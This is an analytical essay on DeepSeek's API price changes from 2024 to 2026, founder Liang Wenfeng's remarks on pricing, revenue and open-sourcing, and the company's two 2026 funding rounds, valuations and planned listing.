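The table gives DeepSeek's main list prices in dollars per million tokens, assuming uncached input. The last column gives the cost of the earlier contracts job, which reads one million tokens and writes 200,000. The prices before 2026 come from DeepSeek's release notes. Apidog, an API software company, recorded the April 2026 prices. The August prices come from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, and the September prices from Franzen (2026), *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*.

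| From | Model | Input | Output | Contracts job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | V2 | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.20 |
| January 2025 | R1 | $0.55 | $2.19 | $0.99 |
| February 2025 | V3 | $0.27 | $1.10 | $0.49 |
| September 2025 | V3.1 | $0.56 | $1.68 | $0.90 |
| September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | $0.28 | $0.42 | $0.36 |
| April 2026 | V4-Flash | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.20 |
| April 2026 | V4-Pro | $1.74 | $3.48 | $2.44 |
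| May 2026 | V4-Pro, after the 75% cut | $0.435 | $0.87 | $0.61 |
| August 2026 | V4-Flash, off-peak | $0.22 | $0.66 | $0.35 |
| August 2026 | V4-Flash, peak | $0.44 | $1.32 | $0.70 |
| August 2026 | V4-Pro, off-peak | $0.66 | $1.98 | $1.06 |
| August 2026 | V4-Pro, peak | $1.32 | $3.96 | $2.11 |
| September 2026 | V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.27 |
| September 2026 | V4.1-Flash, peak | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.54 |

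The table lists what DeepSeek charged for models that differ a great deal in ability, so it doesn't show what a fixed level of quality cost. R1 also cost more to use than its row suggests, because it writes out long chains of reasoning and customers pay for those tokens too.

The sharpest reversal in DeepSeek's prices over these two years came in the summer of 2026. Jiang (2026), in *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*, says the 75% cut in May set off a new price war in China. At the end of June, with that war still going on, DeepSeek announced that it would charge double during Beijing's working hours. V4-Pro's output was to cost $1.77 at peak times. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) compared the plan to electricity pricing.

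The actual increase, on 17 August, was much larger, because DeepSeek raised the off-peak price as well. *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026) reported a rise from $0.28 to $1.32 at peak, which matches the change in V4-Flash's output price. V4-Pro's peak output price rose above its April launch price. *DeepSeek不再白菜价？* (刘晓洁, 2026), by Liu Xiaojie of the Chinese business outlet Yicai, calculated that V4-Pro's new prices were 1.5 to 12 times the old ones, with the steepest rise on cached input. One developer told Liu that DeepSeek now cost as much as comparable models.

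Within a month DeepSeek cut prices again, when it released V4.1-Flash on 10 September. DeepSeek (2026) said that the new design made each user cheaper to serve and that it was "passing the savings on". Liang had given Waves much the same reason in 2024. The new model needs a quarter of the GPU memory for its cache and an eighth of the disk space. The price of cached input, which depends most directly on that storage, fell by 60%, while the off-peak price of output fell by only 9%. DeepSeek also began to bill requests for V4-Pro at the cheaper model's rates.

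Off-peak, V4.1-Flash costs 1 yuan for input, as DeepSeek-V2 did, and 4 yuan for output, twice DeepSeek-V2's price. Liu gives these prices in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续* (刘, 2026), whose title describes the price war as continuing. Yang Liang's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 新版本发布* (杨亮, 2026) reports that an updated version came out on 17 October at the same prices.

### From "slightly above cost" to "six times"

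Taken literally, a price slightly above cost and a price that returns six times the cost are different policies, so Liang may have changed his pricing rule between 2024 and 2026. By then DeepSeek had become famous, its models had improved, and customers would pay more.

But he may also have been talking about different costs. The ten-month rule compares revenue with the purchase price of machines that serve paying customers. A company must also pay for many other machines, including those that train new models, run experiments, serve free users or stand idle. If machines that earn six times their price make up one sixth of all the machines DeepSeek owns, their revenue only just covers the price of them all, with nothing left for salaries. In the same meeting Liang described a company whose revenue did not yet cover its research.

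The 2024 price can fit both descriptions, depending on the server's load. A fully loaded DeepSeek-V2 server would have earned about $368,000 in ten months, and one at 35% load about $129,000. High-Flyer had paid roughly 100,000 yuan per chip for its A100s, or some $120,000 for eight, and the H800 is a newer and more expensive chip. At 35% load, the server would probably have earned slightly more than its rent but not paid for itself in ten months. At full load, it might have met the later rule at the same price. Much of the difference between the two statements could therefore come from how Liang counted.

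One weakness of the different-costs reading is that most people would take "cost" in Liang's answer to mean the cost of running the model, since Yu had asked him about the price of an API. Liang did not say he was including research or idle machines.

Neither rule easily explains the price increases of August 2026. If V4-Pro's old prices already recovered the cost of a machine in ten months, then raising the off-peak price of output to 2.25 times its old level, and that of uncached input to 1.5 times, would shorten the payback to between four and seven months, given the same traffic and hardware prices. DeepSeek said the new peak and off-peak prices were meant to allocate its resources more sensibly and did not mention higher costs. More expensive chips could account for part of the rise. The simplest explanation is that DeepSeek had more demand than its machines could serve and raised its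 prices, as most companies would.

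## What DeepSeek later did about customers and outside money

DeepSeek's best chance to become a consumer company came around the Spring Festival of 2025, when R1 brought millions of users to its free app. Liang had told Waves that winning users was not the main purpose of his prices, but he now had to decide whether to try to keep them.

### The users of early 2025

In the unconfirmed transcript of his May 2026 meeting with investors, Liang says that DeepSeek worked hard to serve the new users but did not try to retain them or make money from them. He calls these users sesame seeds and says the watermelons lie further ahead, in AGI. He thinks that spending heavily to compete with ByteDance for users could have worked but would have gained DeepSeek nothing important. He says that at one point the company did not even want to keep serving the users, but they stayed anyway.

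The website and app stayed free, which fits Liang's account. But he also says DeepSeek kept serving their users because doing so cost little and the users might be useful one day. He also implies that the company did not have much money in 2025, so it may have been unable to outspend ByteDance.

### Revenue and "want it all"

Liang described the API business as a by-product (副产品) of AGI research. A few people maintained it, there were no sales staff, and customers came on their own. But he thought it could bring in several hundred million dollars in 2026 if demand kept growing and DeepSeek could buy enough chips. He said a billion dollars in revenue would cover research and every other cost.

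Early results were much smaller. *DeepSeek科创板IPO加速，中信或为辅导机构* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, cites reports that DeepSeek had revenue of 475 million yuan (about $71 million) in the first seven months of 2026, and a net loss of 715 million yuan. To reach even $200 million for the year, DeepSeek would need average monthly revenue from August to December about two and a half times that of the first seven months. The price increases in August may have helped.

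The same site put the API's gross margin, which leaves out research, at 82.9%. That means API revenue was about 5.8 times the cost of providing the service, yet the company as a whole spent about 2.5 times what it took in. This supports the reading that Liang's "six times" profit covers only the machines that serve paying customers. It also suggests that DeepSeek put research before profit in 2026, since it could have cut its losses by doing less research.

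Liang told the investors that DeepSeek had been commercialising all along without making that its goal, and that a complete turn to commerce was "very distant" (很遥远). One of them asked whether Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, was a model for DeepSeek. He said no, because DeepSeek, unlike Bell Labs, needs to commercialise. It is a company, he said, and the government will not give it a cent.

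Another investor asked how Liang would balance pure AGI research against the capital markets once DeepSeek had public shareholders. According to a partial English transcript in The Low Down, a business newsletter, he answered that "we can do both – we want it all". This sounds like a reversal, because Yu had praised DeepSeek in 2024 for giving up "wanting it all".

The Chinese wording doesn't support that reading. Yu said 既要又要 about models and applications, while Liang said 就都要, roughly "then we'll have both", about research and the capital markets. He was not taking back her phrase, and he spent much of the meeting praising restraint (克制).

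Still, Liang's position has changed. In 2024, Yu found no full plan for making money. By 2026, Liang had a rough revenue forecast, and he said that if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek would put everything into selling its API, which he thought could support a listed company. DeepSeek says it gives products little thought, but 华尔街见闻 reported that in September the company advertised 150 jobs, equal to half its existing staff of about 300, in a team whose work includes agents (software that uses a model to carry out tasks).

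### The promise to stay open

DeepSeek has so far kept Liang's 2024 promise not to go closed source. In 2026 he said that DeepSeek serves its customers the same models it publishes and does not keep a better version for itself.

Liang was less definite about the future. He said DeepSeek will publish models and "may" (可能) include its strongest ones, because he sees no clear advantage in keeping them closed. This is one word in an imperfect transcript, but it is weaker than what he told Waves.

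Liang's reasons for open source also became more commercial. In 2024 he called it more a cultural act than a commercial one, but he later told the investors that it was both part of the company's vision and good business. He argued that AI might come to account for 10% of the economy and that no company could keep that much for itself, because one that tried would lose to a rival content with less. He also argued that sharing the models wins goodwill and gives the staff a reason to stay.

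If other companies learned to run the models as cheaply as DeepSeek does, the business argument would weaken, and the promise would depend more on the culture Liang described in 2024.

### The first round, June 2026

DeepSeek began its first outside funding round in April 2026 and closed it in June, raising about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Liang was the largest backer, putting in about 20 billion yuan "out of his own pocket", according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*.

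*知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调* (2026), from the Chinese finance portal 金融界, lists the other investors. Tencent put in about 10 billion yuan, and the battery maker CATL and an affiliated fund about 5 billion. NetEase, JD.com and two investment firms each put in about 3 billion, two smaller investors 1.5 billion each, and a state fund for AI 0.98 billion. Outsiders thus supplied about 31 billion. Liang's share brings the total to 50.98 billion, so the list is probably complete.

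Everyone except the state fund had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, according to a second article on the portal, 金融界's *传DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026). These investors got no votes in DeepSeek and cannot sell for five years, but they received financial information early and the first right to invest in later rounds.

In 2023 Liang had said that venture capital firms wanted a product soon and a way to cash out. His 2026 investors agreed to wait a long time to cash out and accepted that they couldn't demand a product. Liang could be choosy about outside money because DeepSeek was famous by then and he was supplying 40% of the funding himself.

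Reports differ on DeepSeek's valuation after the round. Jiang gives about 400 billion yuan. Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, cites a Reuters range of $52 billion to $59 billion, the top of which is about 400 billion yuan. The state fund's stake implies a valuation near the bottom of that range. Cailian Press's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地* (2026) reports that the company register lists the stake at about 0.28%, and dividing the fund's 0.98 billion yuan by 0.28% gives 350 billion yuan, or roughly $52 billion.

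### The leak and the second round

By mid-July DeepSeek was looking for another 50 billion yuan. Then Liang's remarks to the first investors spread on Chinese social media. Stanciuc (2026), in *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*, cites a Bloomberg report that Liang told prospective backers in person or by phone to hold off. He was frustrated that the public had learned what he said about China's dependence on Nvidia and how far China trails the United States. The host of the May meeting had asked the investors not to share numbers, including how many chips DeepSeek had.

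The leak delayed the round, but investors eventually put in twice the original target. Before the pause, DeepSeek wanted a valuation of about 480 billion yuan, not counting the new money, and investors ultimately accepted about 510 billion. According to 金融界's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026), which relays two reports by the American outlet The Information, the round was complete by 22 October and raised 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors, including the chipmakers SMIC and CXMT.

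DeepSeek has not announced the amount, but it had to register its new owners. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reported on 20 November that the partnership for the second round holds 17.3% of the company, and put DeepSeek's value at about 615.5 billion yuan, or $91.7 billion. The stake and the reported sums roughly agree:

- 17.3% of 615.5 billion yuan = 106.5 billion yuan
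- 105.5 billion / 615.5 billion = 17.1%

Tencent's share implies a similar total. Its affiliates supplied about 9.6% of the partnership's money, so if they put in the reported 10 billion yuan, the total was about 104 billion. The register contains no valuation, so the sums in yuan still depend on press reports.

DeepSeek's registered capital rose from about 16.45 million yuan to 19.9 million, and the increase is 17.3% of the new total. The investors therefore bought newly issued shares, so their money went to DeepSeek, not to Liang or other existing owners.

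| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Reported complete | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| Raised | about 51 billion yuan | about 105.5 billion yuan |
| Value afterwards | 350 to 400 billion yuan | about 615.5 billion yuan |
| Largest contributors | Liang, 20 billion | Tencent and CATL (with its chairman), 10 billion each |
| Lock-up | five years for most investors | three years expected for new investors |

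The shorter lock-up is meant to suit a stock market listing. In July, 华尔街见闻's *报道：Deepseek准备最快今年申请IPO* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek wanted its accounts ready by the end of December and would apply to list around the turn of the year. In September, Reuters reported that DeepSeek had chosen the broker CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. 金融界 wrote that CITIC had begun examining the company, but that the two had not signed the formal agreement for the coaching that precedes a Chinese listing. An entity under CITIC then supplied about 7.7% of the money in the second round.

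### Options and chips

Liang told the investors that DeepSeek's only core interest was keeping its team together. If nobody left, he said, the company would certainly reach AGI sooner or later. He had already called the team DeepSeek's moat in the 2024 Waves interview, and he now also called losing the team the company's biggest risk.

Outside money reduces that risk through stock options, which let employees buy shares later at a fixed price. While DeepSeek had no outside investors, no one had put a price on its shares, so the staff could not tell what their options were worth. Meanwhile the rival start-up Zhipu listed in Hong Kong, and its shares rose more than twentyfold. 金融界 names three researchers who left DeepSeek for Xiaomi, ByteDance and Tencent, one of them for a package worth nearly 100 million yuan. (Tencent was also the largest outside investor in the first round.)

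Liang said the first round had largely removed the danger, because the staff's options were now worth a lot. The worry evidently remained, since 凤凰网's *消息称DeepSeek已聘请中信证券进行上市辅导，冲刺IPO* (2026), which relays the Reuters report, says he hoped to use money from the listing to offer key researchers better equity.

The other reason for taking outside money was to buy chips, which Liang wanted to do as fast as he could find them at a reasonable price. He said DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips in May 2026, most of it added in the previous month or two. He estimated that the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters for each token, while Chinese models use tens of billions. Training a model as large as the American ones would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's newest, and Huawei had promised DeepSeek 16,000.

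The need to buy chips explains the first round better than the second. Liang said his purchasing department would do superbly to spend 20 billion yuan in 2026, less than half of what the first round raised. DeepSeek then raised another 105.5 billion. It may be saving for much larger models, since Liang also said that even 50 billion yuan would not pay for one on the American scale. Yicai Global attributes the bigger target to investor demand. Covering losses can't have been the reason, because at the reported rate of loss, the outside investors' 31 billion yuan from June would last about 25 years.

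### Was money ever the problem?

In 2024 Liang said that DeepSeek's problem had never been money, only the embargo on advanced chips. At a meeting in 2026 he again said that "money is certainly not the problem" (钱肯定不是问题). But he also recalled at that meeting that DeepSeek had started with little money and few chips. He blamed the gap with the United States partly on China's smaller investment, and said DeepSeek could not afford as much high-quality, hand-labeled training data as its American rivals.

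The 2024 remark makes more sense as a description of DeepSeek's situation at the time. Extra money is of limited use to a company that can't buy the chips it wants. Once DeepSeek could get them in large numbers, it needed much more money.

Liang's statement that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money "in the short term" has held up better. The first funding round began 21 months after the interview and closed two months later. Few people would call 21 months the short term, especially in an industry where models are out of date within a year, so the fundraising does not contradict him.

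DeepSeek later gave up the independence that many readers admired. When ChinaTalk introduced the interview to English readers, it described DeepSeek as "fully funded by High-Flyer". Two years later the company had dozens of outside investors. TMTPost's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光* (2026) puts state capital at 27% of the second round, or about 28 billion yuan. This seems at odds with Liang's remark about the government not giving him a cent, although a shareholder, unlike a grant-giver, expects a return. Yicai Global wrote that attention had turned to whether DeepSeek could deliver commercial results.

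### Idealism without a charter

Nothing in DeepSeek's legal structure requires Liang to follow his ideals. Its owners' earnings are not capped, and no foundation with a public mission controls the company. His other business, High-Flyer, exists to make as much profit as it can. If DeepSeek succeeds, he will gain far more than anyone else.

The usual figure for Liang's stake is about 84%. It must predate the second round, because 84% plus the new investors' 17.3% exceeds 100%. Unless he bought some of the new shares himself, the round would have cut his stake to about 69%, which would still be worth more than 400 billion yuan at the October valuation.

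The case for Liang is that his control protects the research. An investor without a vote can't force DeepSeek to build an app or close its models. A source told Jiang that Liang led the first round so he could keep steering the company towards AGI. His aims have been fairly stable. When Yu first wrote about DeepSeek in May 2023, the company had already said it wanted to build human-level AI and not merely copy ChatGPT. Three years later, Liang told investors who were putting in billions that their most obvious source of returns was a by-product.

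He has also passed up business, which suggests that his commitment to research is more than talk. When OpenAI's video generator Sora appeared, many Chinese companies rushed to build their own. Liang called video generation a good business, but said DeepSeek would not enter it because it had little to do with making models more intelligent.

But founder control protects research only while the founder wants it to. Liang also told the investors that giving up some profit now was a strategy, because it made DeepSeek more likely to reach AGI, whose commercial value he did not doubt. His conduct so far is consistent with both idealism and the patient pursuit of a much larger reward later.
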